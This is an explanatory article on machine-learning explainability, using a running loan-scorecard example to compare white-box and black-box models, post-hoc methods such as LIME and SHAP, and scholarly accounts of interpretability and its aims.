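# Explainability from black-box to white-box models, and the reasons given for it

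## What black-box and white-box models are

In machine learning, explainability is the umbrella term for every way of making a model, or one of its decisions, understandable to people. Models range from white-box to black-box. A white-box model, also called a transparent or glass-box model, has a structure that lets a person see how each output arises. People cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. This lack of access or understanding is called opacity. People who ask for explainability may want any of four things: readability (how easily a given person can work out what a model will predict), justifiability (whether anyone can give good reasons for the decision), interpretability (knowledge of how the model's parts produce the output) or bias detection (finding that the model relies on wrong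 or unfair grounds).

A model here is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A developer chooses its general form, and a training program then searches for the numbers or rules that best fit a record of past cases. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe the training data as the digital traces that people leave in daily life. A bank's record would hold the incomes, jobs and debts of earlier borrowers, and whether each one repaid. After training, the bank enters the facts about a new applicant, and the model estimates the risk of default.

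Training data rarely determine a single model. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) trained one small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting numbers, and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy, each giving a different picture of the data. Two models can therefore agree on nearly every case but work quite differently inside, and a person may be able to follow only one of them.

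### One applicant, five models

Suppose a bank scores each applicant's risk by adding up four lines and refuses the loan if the total is 0.50 or more. The applicant has a monthly income of 900, a steady job and two recent defaults (unpaid debts). The last column shows the same applicant with one default.

| Line of the scorecard | Two defaults | One default |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
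| Add 0.25 for each recent default | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Add 0.15 if monthly income is under 1,200 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Subtract 0.10 if the job is steady | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Risk | 0.65 (refused) | 0.40 (granted) |

A person can work out a lot from this card by hand. The two defaults contributed most to the refusal. A pay rise to 1,200 would only have lowered the score to 0.50, and the loan would still have been refused. If one of the defaults is a clerical error, the applicant knows that correcting it will get them the loan. The card also shows which factors play no part in the decision, such as age or address. It does not show whether 0.25 is a sensible amount to add for a default.

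A learning algorithm can produce scorecards this simple without relying on human rules of thumb. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. The algorithm chose the scorecard's five lines and the points for each, which are either plus or minus one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a total of 1 means 50.0%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

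A decision tree puts the applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. This bank could use a very short tree that refuses anyone with two or more recent defaults. It would also refuse anyone with one recent default, an income under 1,200 and no steady job, and approve everyone else. This tree makes the same decision as the scorecard for every possible applicant, but the reasons can differ. On the scorecard, the applicant's low income adds 0.15 to the risk. The tree refuses the applicant at the first test, for having two or more recent defaults, without checking income. Each explanation is true of its own model, so even two white-box models can give different correct explanations for the same refusal.

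Guidotti and colleagues note that each path through a tree amounts to an if-then rule. Rudin's paper includes a real example of a rule list, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Its only rules are to predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and to predict no arrest for everybody else.

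A generalized additive model keeps the scorecard's addition but replaces the fixed points with one curve per input. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write it as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of the curve for input $j$ at this applicant's value. The link function $g$ converts the predicted risk, $E[y]$, to the scale on which the contributions add up. With invented numbers, the applicant might start at −1.5, gain 1.6 for two defaults and 0.9 for an income of 900, and lose 0.4 for the steady job. The sum is 0.6, which the usual conversion for yes-or-no outcomes turns into a risk of 0.65. If the curve for defaults is at 0.6 for a single default, the sum drops to −0.4 and the risk to 0.40. A person can look up these four numbers and inspect each full curve to see, for example, whether risk falls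 smoothly with income or drops suddenly at some threshold.

The software package that Nori and colleagues describe includes a modern version, the explainable boosting machine. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, cycling through the inputs one at a time in very small steps so that the order of the inputs does not matter. At prediction time, each curve serves as a lookup table. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which usually improve accuracy but have to be read as two-way charts instead of curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) presents it as a leading glass-box model, partly because the terms of the sum account exactly for each prediction.

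An ensemble pools the outputs of many models. Breiman's preferred kind was the random forest, a large set of decision trees that differ because the training program grows each one partly at random. At every branching point, for example, the program may consider only a few randomly chosen inputs. Each tree uses the applicant's details to cast one vote, and the majority decides. Out of 300 trees, 195 (65%) might vote for refusal; with one default, the number might be 120. Anyone can print out a single tree and trace the applicant's path through it. But there are 300 such paths, with different tests in different orders, and the refusal results from all the votes combined. Breiman called tracing a vote among just 100 trees a Herculean task.

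A neural network passes the three facts through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total and passes on the result. A network with two layers of 50 units, tiny by current standards, has 2,801 learned numbers for this one loan decision. It might also put the applicant at 0.65. A person with access to the network could check every multiplication and still learn very little, because no single number in the network is the effect of a recent default, as 0.25 is on the scorecard. That effect is spread over thousands of products and changes with the other inputs.

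### Too complex or kept secret

The network and the forest are black boxes because they are complex. Rudin also counts any proprietary model as a black box, however simple it is. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate the risk of a further arrest. Experts designed it from surveys with more than 130 factors, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. By the same reasoning, the loan scorecard is a black box to the applicant if the bank declines to show it, though it is still a white box to the bank.

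The distinction between secrecy and complexity matters because the remedies differ. Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does little about its complexity. If a bank posted all 2,801 numbers of its network online, its applicants would be about as puzzled as before. Many commercial models are both secret and complex, so a model may still be a black box after a company discloses it.

Grey-box models fall between the two, with some parts that a person can follow and others that a person can't. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) uses the term for any model that is neither black-box nor white-box. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) uses it more narrowly, for a deliberate combination of black-box and white-box parts, such as a neural network joined to a linear regression. A loan scorecard would be grey-box in either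 sense if one of its lines came from a network that reads bank statements. The applicant could see how much that line counted, but not how the network produced the figure. The exact boundaries are disputed, partly because a decision tree or linear model can itself grow too large to follow, as Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) point out in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

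Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For complex models, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains the model's behaviour after it has been trained. The two dominant methods can both work without access to the model's internals.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a simple model around a single case. Take the neural network and its score of 0.65. The LIME program makes altered copies of the applicant and runs each through the network. With one default in place of two the output might fall to 0.42, with an income above 1,200 it might fall to 0.58, and without the steady job it might rise to 0.68. The program makes thousands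 of such copies, often changing several facts at once, and gives the most weight to those closest to the real applicant. Then it fits a short linear formula to the results, here perhaps 0.23 per default, 0.07 for the low income and −0.03 for the steady job. Of all the short formulas it could fit, LIME looks for the one that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_k c_k \,(b_k - s_k)^2 + P$$

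For each altered copy $k$, $b_k$ is the black box's output, $s_k$ is the short formula's output and $c_k$ is a weight that is smaller for copies further from the real applicant. $P$ is a penalty that keeps the formula short. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies. Explaining one prediction of an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

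The formula holds only for cases close to the one being explained. For an applicant with no defaults and a high income, LIME might return quite different weights from the same network, and both sets of weights could be accurate for the cases they describe.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), splits a prediction into a base value, which is the model's average output, and one contribution per input:

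$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

An input's effect can depend on what one already knows about the case. Ignoring the job, suppose a model's average output is 0.15. For people with two defaults the average is 0.45, for people with a low income it is 0.25, and for people with both it is 0.65. Counting the defaults first credits them with 0.30 and the income with 0.20. Counting the income first credits it with 0.10 and the defaults with 0.40. SHAP averages over the orders, which gives 0.35 to the defaults and 0.15 to the income. Added to the average of 0.15, these give 0.65. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations of this additive form, only this division of credit meets three conditions. The parts must sum to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input whose effect grows must never lose credit. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so the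 software usually approximates the values.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, with an applicant just like the one above. They start from a base of 0.4, add 0.3 for two recent defaults and 0.2 for an income of 900, and subtract 0.1 for the stable job, which gives 0.8 and leads to a refusal. They also show how to rank the inputs by importance for the whole model, by averaging the size of each input's contribution over many applicants.

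For a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the weight times the input's distance from its average, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, so a reader can work out the values for the scorecard by hand. Suppose applicants have 0.4 recent defaults on average, 40% earn under 1,200 and 80% have a steady job. The average score is then 0.18. The defaults contribute 0.25 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.40, the income 0.15 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.09 and the job −0.10 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.02. Added to the average, these give 0.65 as before. The scorecard takes off 0.10 for a steady job, while the SHAP value is only −0.02. Both figures are correct, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average and most applicants have steady jobs too. Someone who sees only the SHAP values could easily conclude that losing the job would hardly change the score.

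### From MYCIN to language models

Early artificial intelligence had less need of such methods. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, used rules supplied by experts. Rule 009, for example, stated that a round (coccus) gram-negative organism was probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how doctors could question the program during a consultation. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, which conditions were already met and which one was still open. Typing HOW after an established fact showed the rule that had produced it, or reminded the doctor that they had entered it earlier. Even so, Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that systems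 of this generation did not give users what they needed to understand them, and were too brittle for real-world complexity.

Systems that learn from data became dominant, but statisticians were slow to adopt them. In 2001 Breiman described two cultures in his profession. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a simple, readable equation for how nature produces the data and then fitted it to the data. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged an algorithm by how well it predicted. The black box in his essay is, at least at first, nature itself. Breiman sided with the minority, though he gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the result later. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability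 must trade off.

By the mid-2010s opaque methods were outperforming more transparent ones, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether soldiers and intelligence analysts could rely on them. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency drew up a programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some of the work altered neural networks to learn features people could name, some developed models that were interpretable from the start, and some inferred explanations from a black box's inputs and outputs, as LIME does. Gunning and Aha write that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it cared about what the human user understood.

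Today's large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, are among the most opaque models. They have billions of weights, while the loan network had 2,801. Some developers publish the weights, so those models are no longer secret, but they are still complex. Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply. When MYCIN was asked for its reasons, it displayed the rule it was using. A language model generates more text, which may or may not match the computation that produced the answer.

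## How scholars draw the line between opaque and transparent models

Nearly everyone would put a four-line scorecard at the white-box end and a language model with billions of weights at the black-box end. Scholars disagree about why, and about where to place a model that is simple in one respect and complicated in another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He split transparency into three levels, and many later authors start from his list.

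### Lipton's three levels

A whole model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and learned numbers and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Working through the loan scorecard takes a few seconds. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude.

Simple model types can do badly on this test. A linear model that takes in 10,000 gene measurements has the same form as the scorecard, but it needs 10,000 multiplications, which would take almost 28 hours at ten seconds each. The loan network with 2,801 learned numbers needs 2,700 multiplications per applicant, which would take seven and a half hours. Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable just because of its type, and that a large enough one could be less transparent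 than a compact neural network.

A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, too many for a person to read. But each applicant passes through only 20 of the questions, so a person can trace a single decision in a minute or two. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

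A model is decomposable if each input, learned number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The gene model passes this test if a biologist knows what each measurement is, but the loan network fails because none of its weights stands for a recent default. The gene model is therefore more decomposable, although the network is more simulatable. Lipton notes that requiring meaningful inputs rules out some models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. For example, a scorecard with four lines labelled "component 1" to "component 4" would be impossible to interpret, even though the score would be easy to calculate.

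Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. That would reassure a bank that retrains its model automatically every month. Neural networks have no such guarantee. For example, Breiman's 100 training runs produced 32 different solutions. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, although they can explain their decisions afterwards.

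### What a weight means

Even in a decomposable model, the meaning of a weight can depend on which other inputs are included. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A transparent model can mislead if it leaves out a relevant input. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 people are frail, and 1,600 of those get vaccinated. Of the 8,000 others, 1,600 get vaccinated. The vaccine cuts everyone's risk of flu by five percentage points, from 25% to 20% for the frail and from 6% to 1% for the others. Then 336 of the 3,200 vaccinated people catch flu (10.5%), compared with 484 of the 6,800 unvaccinated (7.1%). A model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of about +3.4 points. Adding frailty as a second input changes that weight to −5.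 Both models are easy to read, but a reader of the first might well conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, list eight such difficulties and conclude that linear models need as much explaining as complex ones. A weight is usually read as the effect of one more unit of an input while all the others stay constant. Their best point is that hardly any real case fits this description when two inputs nearly always rise and fall together. They also point out that a straight line misrepresents curved relationships, such as hotel bookings that rise with temperature until midsummer and then fall.

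Two of Salih and Wang's other objections are weaker. The first is that developers often rescale inputs before training, so a weight no longer refers to euros or years, but anyone who kept the original scale can convert it back. The second is that a linear model's weights are averages over all the training cases, so they cannot show a rejected mortgage applicant what counted against them. But multiplying each weight by the applicant's own value does show this, as in the loan scorecard example.

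Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, settles much of this dispute by distinguishing understanding a model from understanding something with a model. The first means knowing what the model will predict for various inputs, and the second means using it to learn about the world. The one-input flu model is clear in the first sense, since anyone can see that it gives vaccinated people a higher score. It misleads only people who want to know what vaccines do. Räz accepts Lipton's point about unstable weights but treats it as a problem for the second kind of understanding. Salih and Wang's strongest objections also concern the second kind. They are good reasons for caution in medicine, where researchers often read weights as findings, but they don't make a linear model a black box.

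### Why simple models are easy to grasp

Most philosophers who write on the subject begin with neural networks and ask what they lack. Räz instead asks what makes simple, white-box models understandable, and he finds two quite different answers.

People understand a linear model through its formula. Each input makes its own contribution, the contributions add up, and the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A decision tree instead divides the possible cases into regions and gives each region one prediction, which can't be inferred from the predictions in other regions. People understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the cases. This works only for small trees, because a tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite set of data, however complicated.

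Räz then looks for mathematical properties that the two types share and finds almost none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone (always rising or always falling). The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give the same prediction for every input.

The distinction between opaque and transparent models still applies to more flexible models. Generalized additive models can fit almost any curve to each input but leave out interactions between inputs. Multivariate adaptive regression splines include interactions, which they build by multiplying simple pieces, each of which is zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other. The product of two pieces could, for example, make risk rise with debt above 5,000, but only for people who earn less than 1,200. After training, the program prunes the model with a rule that trades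 accuracy against complexity, measured as the sum of one part for variables and one for splits. No theory determines how much each part should count, so the developer has to choose.

Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from these cases. Other things equal, a model is harder to grasp if it has more inputs, if it is larger, if the effects of single inputs are more curved, and if more inputs interact in more complex ways. Deep neural networks do badly on all four, but other models can do badly on some and well on others. A small decision tree can involve interactions among many inputs and still be easy to read, because its interactions are only sequences of yes-or-no questions. Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is several things, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but it is still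 clear what counts as a proof.

Rudin describes a spectrum that depends less on size. It runs from fully transparent models, in which a person can see how all the variables jointly relate to each other, to models with only a light constraint on their form. For example, a developer could force the loan network never to lower its risk estimate when the number of defaults goes up. Applicants would then know one thing for certain about an otherwise opaque model. Rudin doubts that a single definition can cover all fields. For tables of data she often favours models with few terms, because people can handle only about seven things at once, but in other fields a short model may be no help.

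### Opaque to whom

The accounts so far treat transparency mainly as a property of the model. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* also considers the people who control the model or try to understand it. It distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret, some people lack the technical skill to read algorithms, and machine-learning algorithms are hard to follow because of their nature and the scale at which people use them. Rudin names secrecy and complexity as sources, but not lack of skill. If a bank published its scorecard only as program code, many applicants could not read it, though a programmer could explain it to them in a few minutes.

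In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel separates three forms of transparency. People may understand the algorithm, how programmers turned it into code, or a particular run of that code on particular hardware and data. Suppose the bank's database records missing incomes as zero, so the scorecard adds 0.15 to the risk of everyone who left the income box blank. The algorithm is a white box and the code may be flawless, but staff who know both could still be puzzled by the refusals until they looked at the run. Creel advises aiming for whichever form of transparency is most useful for the task.

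Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that no system is opaque in itself. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the facts the person could cite to explain what the system does. Which facts are relevant depends on the person's role.

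A loan system has several such roles. A bank teller who types in applications needs to know what kind of entry each field takes and which output to pass on. Back-office staff use the score to make decisions. Software engineers need to know which internal variables turn inputs into outputs so they can repair or improve the system. Applicants, regulators who check for discrimination, and the earlier customers whose records trained the model have their own concerns. Zednik points out that developers usually have access to every weight but are still often the first to ask for an explanation. In some networks, the useful facts concern abstract learned patterns that do not map neatly onto single weights.

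On this view, whether a model is white-box depends on the person trying to understand it, and so do the limits of understanding. Humphreys also defined essential opacity, which no effort by a given person could remove, but Zednik notes that the limit is practical and depends on time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make a system less opaque without changing the system.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe this dependence on the audience as a continuous spectrum of understanding. They argue that people understand a model by reasoning about transparent information using what they already know. To use the weights of a linear model, a person has to know what a coefficient is, whether the developer rescaled the inputs, and what happens when inputs are correlated. Even a small decision tree can mislead people. Sokol and Flach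 cite a study in which people without technical training assumed that the question at the top of a tree concerned the most important factor, which is not necessarily true.

For large trees, Sokol and Flach suggest having a program do part of the reasoning. It could search a tree with a million end points for a similar case with a different outcome, and report the one answer that separates the two. The applicant could follow that explanation even though the tree is no smaller. Sokol and Flach also argue that simulating a model is not the same as understanding it. A person could spend seven and a half hours on the loan network's multiplications and get the right score without knowing why it was high. They propose testing understanding by asking questions, as teachers do.

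Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, object to how participants in this debate use the word "explain". They discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing. One can explain any of its outputs by listing the pixel values, all the weights and the rule that the most probable class wins, and then deducing the result. Philosophers of science have long accepted deductions of this kind as explanations, and greater length does not disqualify them. Complexity prevents people from understanding the explanation, but does not prevent the explanation from being given.

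In their terms, interpreting means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A local interpretation covers only some of the cases. For example, if a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, a local interpretation for positive inputs is that it returns the number unchanged. An approximate interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. LIME's interpretations are both local and approximate.

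Some philosophers reply that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a list of millions of weights explains nothing to a patient. Erasmus and colleagues answer that a bad explanation is still an explanation. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", and neither usage helps a patient understand a diagnosis. But the distinction Erasmus and colleagues draw does show that people can have every fact they need to deduce a published network's output and still be unable to make sense of those facts.

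### Ranking models by computation

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) judge interpretability by what is easy for a computer rather than for a human reader. They choose several questions that a person might ask about a model's decision. For each question, they count one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer it more easily for that class. The models' inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

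They compare three classes of models. Their linear models add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as the loan scorecard does. Their decision diagrams generalize decision trees by letting branches rejoin, and no path tests the same input twice. Their neural networks are standard layered ones.

A version of the scorecard with yes-or-no inputs illustrates what the questions mean. The four inputs are a default this year, a default last year, an income under 1,200 and a steady job. Each default adds 0.25, and the other numbers are as before. An applicant who meets all four conditions scores 0.65, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or above.

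- **Minimum change:** can at most *k* changes to the inputs reverse the decision? Here one is enough, because removing either default brings the score down to 0.40.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** do *k* or fewer facts settle the decision, whatever the other inputs are? The two defaults do, since the score cannot then fall below 0.50. No single fact does.
- **Checking a sufficient reason:** does a given set of facts settle the decision? This year's default and the low income do not, because an applicant with a steady job and no other default would score 0.40.
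- **Counting completions:** if only some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a given outcome? With a default this year, five of the eight combinations lead to refusal.

With four inputs there are only 16 possible applicants, and a computer could simply try them all. With 100 inputs there are more than 10³⁰. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the model in the worst case. For a problem in P, the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but there is no known fast way to find one. For coNP-complete problems, it can quickly check a counterexample, here a combination of inputs that shows the given facts are not enough. The class Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than both, and #P-complete problems, which ask for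 the number of solutions, harder still. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results:

| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, neural networks are harder than decision diagrams on every question and harder than linear models on all but counting, which supports the common opinion that neural networks are more opaque. Whether linear models or diagrams are easier depends on the question. To find a shortest sufficient reason in a linear model, a program only has to rank the facts by their contribution to the decision and keep the top few. In a tree, the answers along an applicant's path are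 always a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist that combines facts from several branches, and finding it is NP-complete even for ordinary trees. Counting is easier for diagrams, because a program can start at the end points and add up the totals on the way to the top. For a linear model, counting is as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

Linear models are at less of a disadvantage in counting than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can count efficiently if the weights are small whole numbers, as on Rudin's scorecard, where the points are plus or minus one. For other linear models it can approximate the count well, but for neural networks it can do neither.

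These classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with few layers. Using a finer measure and limiting the precision of the weights, Barceló and colleagues showed that the minimum-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on a further unproven assumption about the finer classes.

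Later papers add more questions. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) asks how many inputs could change without changing the decision. For the applicant above the answer is two, since the bank would have refused them even with a higher income and no steady job. The question is in P for linear models and diagrams and NP-complete for neural networks, so it doesn't distinguish between the two simpler classes. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies explanations that consider only cases resembling the data, which excludes, for example, a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. It proves that the difficulty of handling a neural network then dominates the overall complexity.

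This approach produces theorems, whereas other accounts rely on judgement, but it measures how much work a computer must do to answer questions about a model. Finding the minimum change is in P for both the scorecard and the linear model with 10,000 gene measurements, though no human could read the linear model. A network with three inputs belongs to the hard class, even though a laptop could answer every question about it immediately. Barceló and colleagues tested whether a formal notion of interpretability matches common opinion, and it mostly does, but they do not claim to have found the right notion.

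### One spectrum or several axes

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) plots models on two axes. "Interpretability" concerns structure, or how well a person can follow or approximate the way a model gets from input to output. "Explainability" concerns scientific content, or how well a person can connect the model to existing knowledge in the field. Newton's law of gravity is high on both. The formulas astronomers use for the density of dark-matter haloes around galaxies are high on interpretability and low on explainability, because astronomers know how each parameter shapes the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that shape. The loan scorecard may be similar, since anyone can see that a default adds 0.25, but the card includes no reason for the amount.

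Gambhir and colleagues stress that the axes are correlated, because a model can't in general be explainable without being interpretable. Someone has to identify what some part of the model does before relating it to physics. They also treat access, published code, documentation and the possibility of retraining as separate from whether a person can follow the mechanism, so their scheme has more than two dimensions. They call their rankings subjective. They place ensembles of decision trees towards the interpretable side, while Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability.

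The examples in this section show why a single line is hard to draw:

| Model | One case traceable by hand | Whole model readable | Parts have meaning | Applicant can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scorecard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret scorecard | Yes, by the bank | Yes, by the bank | Yes | No |
| Published scorecard with anonymous inputs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Published tree with a million end points | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
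| Published linear model with 10,000 inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published network with 2,801 numbers | No | No | No | Yes |

The published scorecard ranks first on any view, but the order below it depends on what one cares about. The secret scorecard beats the published network in three columns and loses in the fourth, and the concept of transparency doesn't determine how much the fourth should count. Several axes therefore fit these cases better than a single spectrum. A single spectrum still works within a family of models, where a tree with ten end points is easier to read than the same tree grown to a thousand. It also works at the extremes, which is probably why it has lasted.

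Conceptual analysis can refute sweeping claims. For example, one linear model with 10,000 inputs is enough to show that linear models are not always readable. It can also show that two people who seem to disagree are talking about different things, as Räz's distinction does for the flu model. But researchers need experiments to establish facts about people, such as how many lines a loan officer can keep in mind or whether seeing a model's structure helps anyone predict what it will do.

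## Four aims of explainability

Developers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with the true outcomes, so the method works equally well for black-box and white-box models. Lipton infers that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. He argues that people demand interpretability when a model's formal objective, predicting well on test data, differs from what matters in use. An employer, for example, wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can rarely train a model directly for ethics or legality.

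Using a model can also change the environment it learned from. Lipton gives the example of credit scores that depend partly on how much of their credit limit people have used. Borrowers can improve such a score by getting a higher limit and spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. A model that did well on past borrowers may then do worse on new ones.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to a related source, the incomplete specification of a problem. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A bank with records of only 200 borrowers is uncertain about the default rate, but it can quantify that uncertainty. If the bank wants to lend fairly but has never decided what "fairly" means, its problem is incomplete, and more records won't fix that. Explanations help by making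 the effects of such gaps visible.

On this account, some models need no explanation, either because their mistakes do little harm or because people have studied and tested the problem so well that they trust the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance shows that high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

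Neither diagnosis specifies what is missing from the score, and the answer differs from person to person. A loan officer may be unable to use the model, an expert may doubt its reasoning, a developer may not know why it works, and a regulator may worry about who bears the consequences of its mistakes. An explanation that resolves one of these four problems may not resolve the others.

### Readability

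Readability matters to loan officers who check a model's decisions and to applicants who want to know what would change the outcome. Many authors call it comprehensibility. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Michalski, who wanted programs to describe what they had learned much as a human expert would, in pieces a person can take in as single "chunks". Because comprehensibility is hard to quantify, researchers usually measure the model's complexity instead.

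Size is quick and easy to measure because a program can count the lines of a scorecard or the end points of a tree without recruiting readers. But it is a poor measure across different kinds of model or different readers. By size alone, the scorecard with anonymous inputs would rank equal to the original.

Testing readers is slower but more direct. A bank could give 20 loan officers the scorecard and ten invented applicants, ask for the decision in each case, and record their times and errors. An officer who overlooks the second default would get 0.40 instead of 0.65 and wrongly approve the loan. A second group should judge the same applicants without the scorecard, since people can guess some decisions from common sense. The scorecard fails if its readers do no better than the second group, or if they are too slow for the job, as two minutes per case would be for a card payment but not for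 a mortgage.

A perfectly readable model can still be absurd. Suppose the bank's training program returns a card that starts at 0.60 and subtracts 0.25 for each recent default, with the lines for income and job as before. For an applicant with a low income and a steady job, the two cards compare as follows:

| Recent defaults | Original card | Reversed card |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 (granted) | 0.65 (refused) |
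| One | 0.40 (granted) | 0.40 (granted) |
| Two | 0.65 (refused) | 0.15 (granted) |

Officers would read both cards equally fast and equally well. The reversed card might also predict well on the bank's own records. If staff used to lend to people with defaults only when a relative guaranteed the loan, those borrowers may have repaid more often than the rest. The test data come from the same records, so the test score would not reveal the problem, but a loan officer who read the card would object at once.

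### Justifiability as agreement with experts

That objection concerns justifiability as Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011) use the word in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*. They judge models separately on accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability, where justifiability means agreement with what experts in the field already know. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) defines one model as more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes. A model must meet hard constraints and should preferably meet soft ones.

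The most common constraint is monotonicity. For example, an extra default must never lower the estimated risk if everything else is equal. Other constraints apply to groups of inputs, such as a preference for repayment history over personal characteristics.

The check is simple for a linear model, because an expert only has to see whether each weight has the expected sign. Trees and rule lists take more work. *Domain knowledge integration in data mining using decision tables* converts each one into a table with one column for each combination of conditions, then repeatedly reorders the conditions to look for violations. For example, moving defaults to the last position puts applicants who differ only in their defaults side by side.

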